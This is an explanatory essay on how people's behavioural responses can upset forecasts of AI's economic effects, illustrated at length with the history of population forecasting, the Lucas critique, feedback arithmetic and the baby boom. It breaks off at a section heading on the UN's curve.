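# How people's responses upset forecasts of AI's economic effects, and what population forecasting shows about them

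## Trend forecasts and endogenous responses

Some forecasters estimate the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on a country's output, employment and wages by extending a past trend. Others list the tasks that machines could do and add up the savings from each. Both methods rely on assumptions about how many children people will have, how many hours they will work, what they will buy when prices fall, how much they will save, which occupations they will train for, and what their governments will tax or forbid. AI may change any of these. If it does, the new behaviour will in turn affect growth and jobs, and the forecast will fail even if the forecaster judged the technology correctly.

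Demographers faced this difficulty long before AI, and anyone can check their forecasts against later censuses. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1982) gave this as a reason to study population rather than society at large, where it is hard to establish even what Marx or Weber predicted. He had already compared 1,000 population forecasts with the outcomes and found ample room for improvement. But in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, Keyfitz (1984) wrote that this check takes 20 or 30 years, about the length of a career, compared with some months for an unemployment forecast. People will likewise act on forecasts of AI's effects in the 2040s long before anyone can check them.

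### Trends, projections and forecasts

*Trend extrapolation* means forecasting a quantity by continuing its past path, or the past paths of its parts. For example, a forecaster might see that output per worker has grown by 2 per cent a year and predict 2 per cent growth for each of the next twenty years. A demographer who extends past trends in births, deaths and migration separately and then combines them is also extrapolating, although this procedure looks more careful.

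Extrapolating a trend works as long as whatever produced the trend persists, which can be a long time. In many of today's rich countries, fertility fell without a break from about 1870 to 1935, and Keyfitz describes forecasting in those years as straightforward, because next year would repeat last year's fall. But knowing why a trend has held so far doesn't tell forecasters when it will end. Observers had a good explanation for the fall in fertility: parents wanted their children to rise in the world, schooling was expensive, and most families could pay for only a few children. That explanation seemed likely to hold indefinitely, but then the baby boom surprised forecasters.

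That embarrassment led statistical offices to distinguish projections from forecasts. P. K. Whelpton, who pioneered the modern method of population forecasting, had called his figures "estimates". Keyfitz recounts that when the birth rate began to rise in the 1940s, the offices needed a way to keep publishing numbers about the future without taking the blame for them. A *projection* is what follows arithmetically from stated assumptions, or, in the words of IPP's *Population projections* (2026), "if such trends continue, then such a population will result". A *forecast* is a best guess at what will happen. The numbers in the two may be identical. According to *Dealing with Uncertainty*, a paper from the Dutch statistical office, a projection becomes a forecast when its author considers its assumptions the most probable ones.

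Users ignored the distinction between projections and forecasts. They assumed that a census office would hardly publish figures nobody could use, so they planned by the published figures. Keyfitz called the arrangement a fiction that suited both sides, since it protected the agency and gave the public its numbers. He also found that agencies often described their assumptions too loosely for anyone to reproduce the calculations. He decided to judge projections as forecasts, which seems right for any figure that people plan by.

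Economic projections are easily misread in the same way. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) supplies the US Congress with budget estimates. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook*, CBO (2026) projects the federal deficit to 2036 on the assumption that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. Congress will pass new laws in that time, some of them because of the projected deficits.

### What a model holds fixed

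Every forecasting model contains *exogenous* quantities, which the modeller supplies, and *endogenous* quantities, which the model calculates. Nothing inside the model can change the exogenous ones. Whether a quantity is exogenous depends on the model, so one economist may treat the birth rate as exogenous while another calculates it from wages and the price of housing.

Forecasters can often sensibly leave a quantity outside their model. Keyfitz's example is a computer company planning a new machine. Population size affects its sales, but the machine will not affect the birth rate, so the company can take the population forecast as given. Where a plan does affect population, he wrote, one could in principle solve for both together. He considered this "mere talk", because economists and demographers knew too little about the link to distinguish the correction from noise.

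The objection is strong against anyone who offers a precise correction, but it is a weaker defence of leaving responses out. Leaving a response out amounts to estimating it at zero, and not knowing its size is no particular reason to choose zero. The size of the plan also matters. A new computer in 1984 could hardly have affected the birth rate, but a technology that changed a whole country's income might.

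Economists measure a response with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity for each one per cent change in another. In a working paper on how it estimated the effects of the 2025 US tax and spending law, CBO (2026) estimates that if the interest rate on ten-year government bonds rises by one percentage point, the cost to a business of using buildings and equipment rises by 6.6 per cent and private investment falls by 4.6 per cent. Dividing the change in investment by the change in cost gives an elasticity of about −0.7, meaning that each one per cent rise in the cost reduces investment by about 0.7 per cent.

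An *endogenous response* is a change in people's behaviour that is caused by the development being forecast and that in turn alters this development. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to raise national output by a tenth. If AI makes workers richer and they take longer holidays, so that output rises by less, the longer holidays are an endogenous response. If they instead take the same amount of holiday but go somewhere warmer, their behaviour has changed but output may not, in which case the change is not an endogenous response.

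Three other things can make a forecast wrong and be mistaken afterwards for people's responses. An outside shock, such as a war or an epidemic, may cut both births and output, but it would have done so without AI. A physical limit applies whatever people decide. For example, a factory cannot draw more current than its cable can carry. An error in the starting data makes the forecast wrong from the first day, before anyone could have responded. If a census misses 3 per cent of the people, a projection based on it starts 3 per cent too low. The encyclopedia article *Projections and Forecasts, Population* describes the real work of a projection as estimating the starting population and choosing future birth, death and migration rates, and calls the rest accounting.

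Limits and responses are the hardest pair to separate, as two theories of population show. Rose Frisch proposed that women's biological capacity to bear children falls when food is short, a mechanism that many researchers dispute. Kingsley Davis proposed that families respond to population pressure by marrying later, having abortions, moving to towns or emigrating. In both accounts, crowding slows the growth that caused it. But only Davis's mechanism depends on people's decisions, which can change with a new law, a new school or a cheap boat ticket, while a biological limit would stay the same.

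A shock has its own causes, so a forecaster cannot infer its size from the forecast. An endogenous response, however, usually grows with the development that provokes it. Few people will rearrange their lives if AI adds half a per cent to incomes, but many will if it doubles them. The bolder a forecast of AI's effects, therefore, the more it needs to account for changes in behaviour.

### Static and dynamic estimates

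Governments have argued for decades about how far estimates should allow for changes in people's behaviour, and the US Congress has adopted accounting conventions on the question. When a bill would change taxes or spending, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the Joint Committee on Taxation estimate its cost, and this estimate is the bill's "score".

Suppose a country where smokers buy 100 million packets of cigarettes a year introduces a tax of one dollar a packet. A purely *static* estimate, which assumes that nobody changes their behavior, gives revenue of $100 million. But some smokers will cut down, and if sales fall by a tenth, the tax raises $90 million. Official scores do include this kind of response, as the Tax Policy Center's *What are dynamic scoring and dynamic analysis?* explains with the same example of a cigarette tax, so the usual complaint that they are "static" is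 only partly true. By convention, they leave out any change in the size of the whole economy. A *dynamic* estimate includes that change. For example, a tax cut may lead people to work or invest more, and the larger economy then yields more tax.

Immigration bills are an exception because they change the number of workers so directly that the two agencies have long counted the effect. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) observe that for other bills, the agencies have published only a limited number of dynamic analyses, generally separate from the official figures that Congress and the public look at.

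Counting the wider economic response can lower or raise a law's estimated cost. For the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017, the conventional estimate was $1.5 trillion over ten years, and the dynamic estimate, which includes that response, was $1.1 trillion. Growth was expected to pay for about a quarter of the cut. For the much larger law of 2025, the dynamic estimate was higher than the conventional one. The figures appear in *OBBBA Dynamic Score Comes In at $4.7 Trillion* (2026), from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a Washington research group. The law costs $4.1 trillion up to 2034 on the conventional basis. CBO expects faster growth to recover $280 billion of that, but it also expects the law to push up interest rates, which adds $405 billion to the government's interest bill. The dynamic cost is therefore $4.2 trillion.

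Other modellers disagree widely about the same law. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers found that dynamic effects would cut the law's cost by $2.1 trillion, while the Budget Lab at Yale found that they would add $1.6 trillion. CBO and the Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, both expect the law to raise output by about 0.7 per cent. Yet the Tax Foundation estimates that dynamic effects would reduce the deficit by $1 trillion, while CBO estimates that they would increase it. The Tax Foundation leaves out the effect of government debt on interest rates and growth. Readers therefore learn little from the label "dynamic" unless they know which responses the modeller included, and a model that includes only the favourable ones can mislead more than one that includes none.

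### The Lucas critique

Suppose a forecaster does include people's responses and takes their size from past data. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, showed why this may still fail. His targets were the large statistical models of the time, which all had roughly one form:

next year's economy = F(this year's economy, policy, θ, chance)

Here F is a set of equations for what people buy, invest and charge, and θ is the set of parameters in those equations, which the modeller estimates from historical data. To compare two policies, the modeller runs the equations under each. The comparison is valid only if θ is the same under both.

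Lucas argued that it will not, an argument known as the *Lucas critique*. The numbers in θ summarise people's decisions, which depend partly on what they expect, and a lasting change of policy changes what it is reasonable to expect. Relations estimated under old conditions can therefore shift when the conditions change.

His simplest example is household spending. Suppose people spend nine tenths of any income they regard as lasting and none of a windfall. A statistician who sees only total income will measure a blend of the two habits. If windfalls account for two thirds of the variation in income, the measured response is 30 cents of spending for each extra dollar. If the government then steadies incomes so that windfalls account for only one third, the measured response rises to 60 cents. People's spending habits haven't changed, but the old equation understates the response by half.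 Forecasters now make some allowance for the difference between lasting and temporary income. CBO, for example, assumes that a temporary tax cut affects household spending less than a permanent one.

The critique became famous through the Phillips curve, the observation that inflation tended to be high when unemployment was low. Models built on it implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once people expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the trade-off disappears. Lucas noted that the terms of the supposed trade-off kept changing from one version of the models to the next.

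Lucas found further evidence in how forecasters worked. They made little use of data from before 1947, re-estimated their equations often, and adjusted them up or down to match recent errors. These adjustments made for good short-term forecasts, and Lucas thought the forecasts would improve further. But he argued that accuracy over a few quarters doesn't prove reliability over decades, because people mostly adapt slowly and forecasters have time to update their equations. He thought technological change also shifts the equations, in a way that a random drift probably describes well.

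The critique establishes that estimated relations can change, but not by how much. Still, an estimate of how people adjust their working hours when incomes grow by one or two per cent a year may be a poor guide to what the same people would do if AI made incomes grow by ten per cent a year.

### The arithmetic of feedback

A small formula shows what a response does to a forecast. Let D be the change that a forecaster predicts with behaviour held fixed, and suppose that people offset a fraction *k* of whatever change actually occurs. The outcome *x* is then D less the part they offset:

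*x* = D − *kx*, which rearranges to *x* = D/(1 + *k*)

Suppose AI would raise output by 10 per cent if everyone worked the same hours (D = 10), and people give up a quarter of any gain by working less (*k* = 0.25). Output then rises by 8 per cent, because a quarter of 8 is 2, and 10 less 2 is 8. The quarter applies to the gain people actually get, not to the forecast gain of 10, which would give 7.5. A response that shrinks the original change is called *damping feedback*.

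If *k* is negative, the response adds to the change, which is called *amplifying feedback*. Suppose each extra point of output leads firms to invest enough to produce another half point. Then *k* = −0.5 and the outcome is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which adds up to 20. At *k* = −1, each round is as large as the last and the sum has no limit. Engineers use the same expression for an amplifier. *The Concept of Feedback* gives the gain with feedback as the original gain divided by one plus the loop gain, where the loop gain corresponds to *k*.

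Amplifying feedback also magnifies the forecaster's mistakes. Raising *k* from 0.25 to 0.35, where feedback is dampening, lowers the outcome from 8 to 7.4, but changing it from −0.5 to −0.6, where feedback is amplifying, raises the outcome from 20 to 25. Forecasts of very fast growth from AI depend on amplifying feedback, so they are highly sensitive to numbers that nobody knows to within 0.1.

### Delay

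People rarely respond at once. A student who chooses a course because of this year's wages reaches the labour market some years later, and Keyfitz estimated that raising a person takes about twenty years. Suppose that people offset a fraction *k* of last period's change rather than this period's. Each period's outcome is then D minus *k* times the previous outcome. With D = 10, the paths are as follows.

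| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| *k* = 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | never |
| *k* = 1.2 | 10 | −2 | 12.4 | −4.9 | 15.9 | −9.0 | never |
| *k* = −0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 20 |

With *k* = 0.8 the path ends near 5.6, the value the formula gives. But an observer would conclude in the second period that the forecast had failed almost completely, and in the third that it had been nearly right. Extending the trend from any two neighbouring periods gives a useless forecast.

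Farm economists have long called this pattern a cobweb cycle. Growers plant based on today's price but sell at a later one, after a lag that runs from one season for corn to some years for fruit trees, according to the reference article *Cobweb Cycles*. A high price leads to heavy planting, then a glut, then a low price and too little planting. Ezekiel (1938), in *The Cobweb Theorem*, distinguished convergent, continuous and divergent fluctuation, which are the first three rows of the table. The early theory assumed that growers expect the latest price to last. *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* recounts how later versions assumed first that growers learn from their errors, and then that they anticipate the cycle. Growers who foresee a glut plant less, which reduces the swings. A large *k* with a long delay is therefore dangerous mainly where people expect current conditions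 to last.

National economies show a gentler version of this. CBO estimates that one extra dollar of demand adds $1.15 to US output over the first four quarters but only $0.50 over eight, because output in the second year is lower than it would otherwise have been. This is largely because the central bank raises interest rates to restrain the inflation that extra demand brings. When interest rates are already near zero, CBO expects the central bank to react less and uses a larger multiplier. So *k* can change with conditions, much as Lucas warned.

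### Responses to the cause

In the formula, people respond to the outcome itself. Such a response can shrink or enlarge a change, but without a delay it cannot turn a gain into a loss. Even with *k* = 9, an expected change of 10 leaves a change of 1, because the response weakens as the change shrinks. In the table, the path falls below zero only when the response is delayed, and then only in alternate periods.

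When people respond to the cause of a change, rather than to the change itself, their response can reverse the change. Suppose a new engine needs 10 per cent less fuel per mile, and fuel is the only cost of driving. With mileage fixed, fuel use falls by 10 per cent. But each mile is now 10 per cent cheaper. If people drive 5 per cent more, an elasticity of about −0.5, fuel use still falls, by 5.5 per cent. If they drive 20 per cent more, an elasticity of about −2, fuel use rises by 8 per cent. Drivers respond to the price of a mile, which stays low even after the fuel saving has vanished, so their response can continue past that point. In much the same way, demand determines whether a labour-saving machine leaves an industry with fewer workers or more.

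Tax cuts can raise output at first and lower it later. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Issues in Tax Reform* (2025) describes how the Joint Committee on Taxation in 2005 analysed tax cuts worth $500 billion over ten years. In that analysis, output rose within the ten years, mainly because people spent more. In the long run, government borrowing drew funds away from private investment, and where the model allowed for this, output ended lower than without the cuts. The boost to spending fades by itself, but the borrowing continues for as long as taxes stay low and no other policy fills the gap, whether output is up or down, and the loss of investment grows with the debt.

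## How population forecasts went wrong

People's responses to the trends being forecast explain a few of the famous failures of population forecasting, but many had other causes. In some cases, forecasters assumed a response that never happened.

### Malthus and Ehrlich on food

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, as America's was roughly doing, while food output can at best rise by the same fixed amount every 25 years. He assumed that Britain had 7 million people and enough food for all of them. After a century of unchecked growth, he calculated, it would have 112 million people and food for 35 million.

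Keyfitz reads this as a conditional warning that food will run short if nothing checks population. It would be absurd as a forecast, since 77 million people cannot live without food, and Malthus did not intend it as one. He expected hunger and disease to check population by raising deaths, and prudent couples to check it by marrying late and having fewer children. Late marriage in response to crowding is damping feedback, so Malthus already had the idea that many later forecasters left out.

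Malthus wrongly expected labourers with better wages to marry sooner and have more children until wages fell back. From the 1870s, British families grew richer and had fewer children. Great Britain had 37 million people at the 1901 census, close to the number he thought its food supply could support, but by then the country imported most of its wheat. His starting population was also too low, since the first census, in 1801, counted about 10.5 million people.

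Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, dropped the condition. He opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines in that decade killed perhaps a few million people. Population grew much as one would have expected in 1968, when there were about 3.5 billion people and the number was rising by 2 per cent a year. At that rate it would have reached 7 billion by 2003, and it did so in 2011.

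Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine failed because the food supply grew. Plant breeders had developed short-stemmed wheat and rice that could take heavy doses of fertiliser. After bad harvests in the mid-1960s, the Indian government imported the new seed and guaranteed farmers a price, and India's wheat crop more than doubled between 1965 and 1972. Governments and farmers were responding to the shortage itself, not to Ehrlich's book, which came out after they had begun.

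### A curve with a ceiling

In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, of Johns Hopkins University, tried to forecast the population of the United States without any theory of why people have children. They fitted an S-shaped curve, the *logistic*, to the censuses from 1790 to 1910. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, give its equation as

*y* = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32 e^(−0.0313*x*))

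where *y* is the population in millions and *x* is the number of years since 1780. As *x* grows, the exponential term shrinks towards nothing and *y* approaches a ceiling of 197.27 million. Put another way, the population grows each year by 3.13 per cent multiplied by the share of the ceiling that is still empty. In 1790, with 4 million people, growth was close to the full rate. In 1910, with 92 million, it was down to 1.7 per cent. The curve therefore contains damping feedback, but a purely mechanical kind, in which nobody decides anything.

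Pearl and Reed's population curve reaches half its ceiling in 1914, four years after the last census they used, so they inferred the upper half of the curve from data on the lower half.

For a while the curve was very accurate. It gave 107.4 million for 1920, when the census counted 105.7 million, and 122.4 million for 1930, when the census counted 122.8 million. For 1940 it was 3.7 per cent too high. Pearl and Reed had said that a population would keep to its curve only if there was no "serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the conditions of its growth, and had promised a new curve if the evidence required it. So Pearl and colleagues refitted the curve to all sixteen censuses, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million.

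The new curve fitted the past better than the old one, with a typical error of 0.88 million against 1.37 million, but it forecast worse. The 1950 census counted 150.7 million people, where the old curve had given 148.7 million and the new one 143.8 million. The refitting had treated the low births of the Depression as evidence of a lower ceiling, just as births were starting to rise. In 1960 Joseph Davis, an economist at Stanford, called the future course of the original curve "wholly unbelievable" in *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*. The population passed the original curve's ceiling in about 1967.

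The proviso about altered conditions protected the theory, because any miss can count as evidence that conditions have changed. It didn't help people using the forecast, who would learn of a change only when the forecast missed.

### Low births and the baby boom

The rival method, which demographers now call the *cohort-component method*, was to project births, deaths and migration separately for each age group and add up the results. Whelpton made the first such forecasts for the United States in 1927. His colleague Arthur Campbell later checked them in *The Expected Growth of Population in the United States*. They were 0.5 per cent too high for 1930, 4.6 per cent too high for 1940, within 0.5 per cent for 1950 and 4.3 per cent too low for 1955. Whelpton had foreseen neither the low birth rates of the Depression nor the high ones after the war, and the 1950 forecast was close only because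 these two errors cancelled. It must still have included too many teenagers and too few small children.

Births had fallen a long way by the time of the next forecasts. The *total fertility rate* of native-born white women in the United States fell from 3.2 in 1921 to 2.1 in 1933. This rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life if current birth rates at each age continued. Experts in the 1930s assumed that fertility would stay about as low as it was, which implied slow growth and rapid ageing, as Stevenson, Clark and colleagues recount in *Don't Panic*.

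The rate rose instead, reaching 2.7 in 1943. In late 1942 Whelpton and Warren Thompson had forecast a population of 137.3 to 137.7 million for April 1945. The actual figure was 139.3 million. After only two and a half years, the forecast was off by more than three times the width of its range, and 1.1 million of the unexpected 1.5 million people were children under five.

The Census Bureau then published a full revision. Whelpton, Eldridge and Siegel (1947), in *Forecasts of the Population of the United States 1945-1975*, gave a range of 152 to 177 million for 1970. In their medium series, without immigration, the population peaked at 164.6 million around 1990 and then shrank.

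Whelpton and colleagues refused to extend the falling fertility curve by formula, because some formulas gave less than one child per woman by 2000. They looked instead for the cause of the fall, and ruled out later marriage, miscarriage and most other candidates until they were left with deliberate family planning. In a study of Indianapolis couples, 98 per cent of those with normal fertility had tried to plan their families. The war had also mixed people from regions with large families and regions with small ones, and experience suggested that such contact lowers the higher birth rate more than it raises the lower. They therefore assumed that fertility would drift down to 1.9 children per woman by 2000 in the medium case and hold at 2.3 in the high case.

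They had two pieces of evidence that pointed the other way. Pollsters had asked women aged 21 to 34 how many children made an ideal family, and the average answer had risen from 2.97 in 1941 to 3.30 in 1945. Whelpton and colleagues attributed the rise to wartime psychology and expected it to pass. They had also found that first births closely followed the previous year's marriage rate, with a correlation of 0.90, and that marriages rose with prosperity. But they left economic swings after 1950 out of the forecast because opinions about the economy conflicted and nobody could predict it. Their reason was sensible, but the omission amounted to assuming an average economy for 25 years.

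By March 1947 the surge in births was clear. About 2 million babies had been born in the second half of 1946, and the forecasters added a projection with a million more births. They still expected a repeat of the early 1920s, when a long decline followed a post-war spurt. Annual population growth had fallen by nearly 65 per cent between 1923 and 1932, and they thought the next drop might be larger.

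Births stayed high for well over a decade. Campbell calculated that even the high forecast series fell short of actual births by 18 per cent for 1945–49 and 27 per cent for 1950–54. Writing in about 1959, he expected the population to reach 177 million, the highest forecast for 1970, in June 1959. The 1970 census counted 203 million.

Whelpton and colleagues' medium assumption about fertility in 2000 was quite good. They had assumed a rate of 1.9 for native white women, and the national rate that year was about 2.1. But the population was 281 million, against 163 million in their medium series, because the children of the baby boom had grown up and had children of their own, and immigrants had arrived in large numbers. The size of a population depends on birth rates in all the earlier years, so a forecaster can be nearly right about the final rate and still be far off on the total.

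Forecasters who had learned from the baby boom then failed to predict its end. Campbell and his colleagues interviewed a national sample of white wives in 1955 and found that the younger ones expected about three children each. Their medium series, based largely on those answers, put the population in 2000 at 312 million, including about 3 per cent whom a census would miss. The wives were mostly right about their own families, and American women born in the early 1930s did have about three children. But women born in the 1950s, who were small children or not yet born at the time of the survey, had about two.

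A Census Bureau working paper, *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections* (2002), covers seventeen of the Bureau's forecasts. Those made up to 1955 set growth too low, and those made from 1957 to 1972 set it too high. Five years out, the growth rate was 49 per cent too low in the 1947 forecast and 29 per cent too high in the 1963 forecast. Assuming that the latest growth rate would continue gave a smaller error in 32 of 51 comparisons. The comparisons overlap a good deal, and the Bureau's forecasts were slightly better on average at twenty years, so this result does not prove its method worthless. But for decades, detailed assumptions about births added little accuracy over the first five or ten years of a forecast. The Bureau's short-term forecasts improved in the 1990s, by which time births had settled down.

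### How large the errors were

*The Accuracy of Past Projections* (National Academies Press, 2000) gives the best general measurement of how accurate population forecasts have been. In it, a panel of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, compared UN and World Bank projections with later estimates.

In 1958 the UN projected that the world would have 6.28 billion people in 2000. By 1998 it expected 6.06 billion, so the projection was 3.6 per cent too high. The projections made from 1958 onward were all too high, by 2.8 per cent on average, largely because births in several countries fell faster in the 1990s than earlier trends had suggested. The 1968 projection was the worst, at 7 per cent too high. It probably did worse than its predecessor because world population growth peaked in the late 1960s, so the latest rates were the highest ever. The UN also revises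 its estimates of past populations. It changed its 1950 figure seventeen times between 1951 and 1996, and it has since raised its estimate for 2000 by about 100 million, which makes the old projections look more accurate.

Population forecasts look more accurate for the world than for single countries, because errors for different countries partly cancel and migration between countries doesn't change the world total. For single countries, the mean error, ignoring its direction, was 4.8 per cent five years ahead and rose by about 2.5 percentage points for each further five years, to 17 per cent at thirty years. For a few countries the error was over 50 per cent. At twenty years, the error averaged 19 per cent for countries with fewer than a million people and 4 per cent for those with more than 100 million.

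Most of the error in short projections came from wrong starting figures, while in long ones more came from wrong rates of fertility, mortality and migration. According to the National Academies Press volume, fertility contributed three to four times as much projection error as mortality, and migration contributed at least as much as fertility. Forecasters predicted the direction of net migration correctly in only 60 per cent of cases.

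The errors were also concentrated among the youngest and oldest people. In fifteen-year projections for Europe and North America, the UN expected 12 per cent too many children under five and 12 per cent too few people aged 80 and over. Between the ages of about 15 and 64, errors for the major regions stayed within 2 per cent. This is why the totals look so accurate. Most people who are 20 today will still be alive at 50, and forecasters can predict that without a theory of behaviour.

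Measuring the error against the change in population is a harder test. The world had about 2.9 billion people in 1958, so the UN was forecasting an increase of 3.4 billion. The actual increase was 3.2 billion, which makes the error 7 per cent, double the error in the total. For the United States, the medium series of 1947 gave 160 million people in 1970, which was 21 per cent below the count. But it allowed for growth of 20 million from 1945, and the population grew by 64 million, so the forecast missed more than two thirds of the growth. Economists who estimate what AI will add to output are forecasting a change, so the error in the change is the fairer guide to how far wrong they could be.

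### Recoveries that did not come

Forecasters in 1946 failed to expect a lasting rise in births, whereas the UN's forecasters have repeatedly expected one since 2010 that did not happen. On his blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy compared UN projections published in 2010, 2012, 2015, 2017 and 2019 with the fertility rates that the UN later recorded. Between 2010 and 2019, South Korea's rate fell from 1.22 to 0.91 and Finland's from 1.86 to 1.36, while the UN kept projecting a rise for both countries. Only the 2019 edition projected a little more decline before the rise. The projections for Italy and the United States look much the same.

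Murphy picked most of his countries because their fertility rates had fallen furthest, so forecasts of stable fertility were bound to do badly on them. Stronger evidence comes from China, India and the United States, which he added for their size and where fertility also fell below the projections. One of his readers, who has published on the subject, objected that fertility had fallen less than the UN expected in most of the countries where future births will be concentrated. The National Research Council had earlier found that long projections for sub-Saharan Africa also set fertility somewhat too low. The UN's errors therefore went in both directions and partly offset each other in the world total.

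It was reasonable to expect a recovery. When couples put off having children, the current fertility rate falls below the number of children they will eventually have, then rises again when they catch up. This partly explains the rise in US fertility after 1933. But a forecaster who includes a recovery in every projection is assuming damping feedback, and that assumption needs as much evidence as the assumption that there is none.

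In 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, projected about 2 billion fewer people in 2100 than the UN's 10.9 billion. The difference came mainly from their different fertility forecasts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections*. The UN has since moved towards the lower projection. It now puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80 per cent, up from 30 per cent a decade earlier, as ThePrint reported in *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*.

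IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* describes an August 2026 paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Their estimates of current fertility are close. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a world rate of 2.25 births per woman, while the economists think the rate is already at or just below the level that keeps population constant, which they put at about 2.20 for the world because more children die in poor countries. They warn that the gap is within the margin of error, according to *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*. Most of the thirty years between the two peaks must therefore come from what each side assumes about future births.

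### Which failures were responses

The table sorts the main failures by cause.

| What forecasters missed | Main causes | Was it a response to the development they were forecasting? |
|---|---|---|
| Food supply in the 1970s | New crops, farm policy | Yes, to the shortage |
| Low US births in the 1930s | The Depression | No |
| The US baby boom | Recovery, delayed births, earlier marriage, perhaps small generations | In part |
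| Fast falls in births in developing countries | Schooling, contraception, government programmes | In part |
| Workers moving to oil states, refugees | Oil money, war, disaster | No |
| Shorter lives than expected in sub-Saharan Africa | AIDS, weak economies and health systems | Mostly no |
| Nigeria's population, which the 1991 census cut by almost 30 per cent | Poor starting data | No |

The economist Richard Easterlin argued that the earlier fall in births led to the baby boom. Few babies in the 1930s meant few young workers in the 1950s, so young men found good jobs easily, married early and had large families. If he was right, the low birth rates that forecasters expected to continue helped to end that trend. His explanation also fits the later fall in fertility, as the large boom generation began looking for work in the mid-1960s.

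This cannot fully explain the boom, because births began rising too early. Among native white women aged 20 to 24, the birth rate rose from 117 per thousand in 1933 to 162 in 1942. Women of that age in 1942 were born around 1920, when American births were near a peak, so they belonged to a large generation. Fertility also rose during the war in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Switzerland. The early part of the boom looks more like a recovery from the Depression and from wartime delays, and slow population growth had not obviously caused either.

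Campbell stressed that couples who had put off marriage and children in the 1930s married and had children in the 1940s, while younger couples were having children sooner than their parents had. Davis shows that 51 per cent of women aged 20 to 24 were married in 1940 and 70 per cent in 1959. Changes in timing alone would have left family sizes unchanged, but the average number of births rose from 2.4 for women born in 1906–10 to about three for those who began having children in the 1950s. Easterlin's mechanism is most plausible for this later part of the boom, when the small generations born in the 1930s had reached their twenties.

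In developing countries, it is harder to tell how much of the fall in birth rates was a response to population growth. India and China ran birth control programmes because their governments feared rapid growth, but it is unclear how much the programmes achieved. China restricted most couples to one child from 1979 to 2015, yet its fertility rate stayed above 1.5 for most of the later years of the rule and fell sharply after the government lifted it. Parents who had more schooling, or who could now expect their children to survive, might have had smaller families whatever the government did.

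If Easterlin was even partly right, the response took about twenty years to appear, because the babies of the 1930s had to grow up first. A demographer who checked the low-fertility forecasts in 1940 would have found births already rising, but this cause could not yet have contributed.

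## How demographers modelled changing behaviour

In 1940, Whelpton already had a way to follow each generation as it aged, but nobody had a rule for how many children a small generation would have. A forecaster would have needed both to predict the births of the 1950s from the low number of births in the 1930s. Demographers have since proposed several rules for fertility. Some describe how fertility usually falls without including the causes, others make births depend on schooling and contraception, and a few model how population and the economy affect each other. Adding causes to the models has not reliably improved forecasts.

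### Following people by age

The cohort-component method starts from the fact that people who are 25 now will be 45 in twenty years if they are still alive. The forecaster divides the population by age and sex, moves everyone up an age group, subtracts deaths, adds or subtracts migrants, and fills the youngest group with the children born in the meantime.

The table projects the female population of an imaginary town that starts with 1,000 women and girls. Everyone under 40 survives the next twenty years, as do four fifths of those aged 40 to 59, and nobody lives past 80. Each woman has one daughter on average. Half of these daughters are born in the twenty-year period that their mothers enter aged under 20, and half in the next. The figures in brackets show what happens if fertility halves at once.

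| Women and girls aged | Start | Year 20 | Year 40 | Year 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 400 | 360 (180) | 380 (145) | 370 (81) |
| 20–39 | 320 | 400 (400) | 360 (180) | 380 (145) |
| 40–59 | 200 | 320 (320) | 400 (400) | 360 (180) |
| 60–79 | 80 | 160 (160) | 256 (256) | 320 (320) |
| All | 1,000 | 1,240 (1,060) | 1,396 (981) | 1,430 (726) |

The 360 girls in year 20 are half of 400 plus half of 320. The 400 women aged 20 to 39 are the original girls, now grown up. If 20 more women of that age had moved to the town, the forecaster would write 420 instead, and the newcomers' daughters would appear in the next column.

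One daughter per woman is just enough to replace each generation, yet the town grows by 43 per cent in sixty years because it starts with so many girls. Demographers call this *population momentum*. When fertility halves, the forecast for everybody over 20 stays correct for twenty years. After that, the error spreads to older age groups. By year 40 the town has half as many women aged 20 to 39 as the forecaster expected, which pushes births further below the forecast.

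Raftery, Alkema and Gerland (2014), in *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations*, write the same steps as two equations:

*n*₁(*t*+1) = Σ *B*ₓ(*t*) *n*ₓ(*t*) + *m*₁(*t*)

*n*ₓ₊₁(*t*+1) = *S*ₓ(*t*) *n*ₓ(*t*) + *m*ₓ₊₁(*t*)

Here *n*ₓ is the number of women in age group *x*, *B*ₓ the number of surviving daughters each of them has during the period, *S*ₓ the share who survive it, and *m* net migration. The equations are accounting identities, so they hold whatever happens. Raftery and colleagues call choosing the future values of *B*, *S* and *m* "the hard part". A forecast for a single year can require dozens of rates, and Stevenson and colleagues observe that forecasters usually base them on current rates and recent trends, so the projected future looks much like the present.

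In this basic form the rates are set outside the model. A large generation in the table has as many daughters per woman as a small one, because *B* does not depend on *n*.

### The UN's curve

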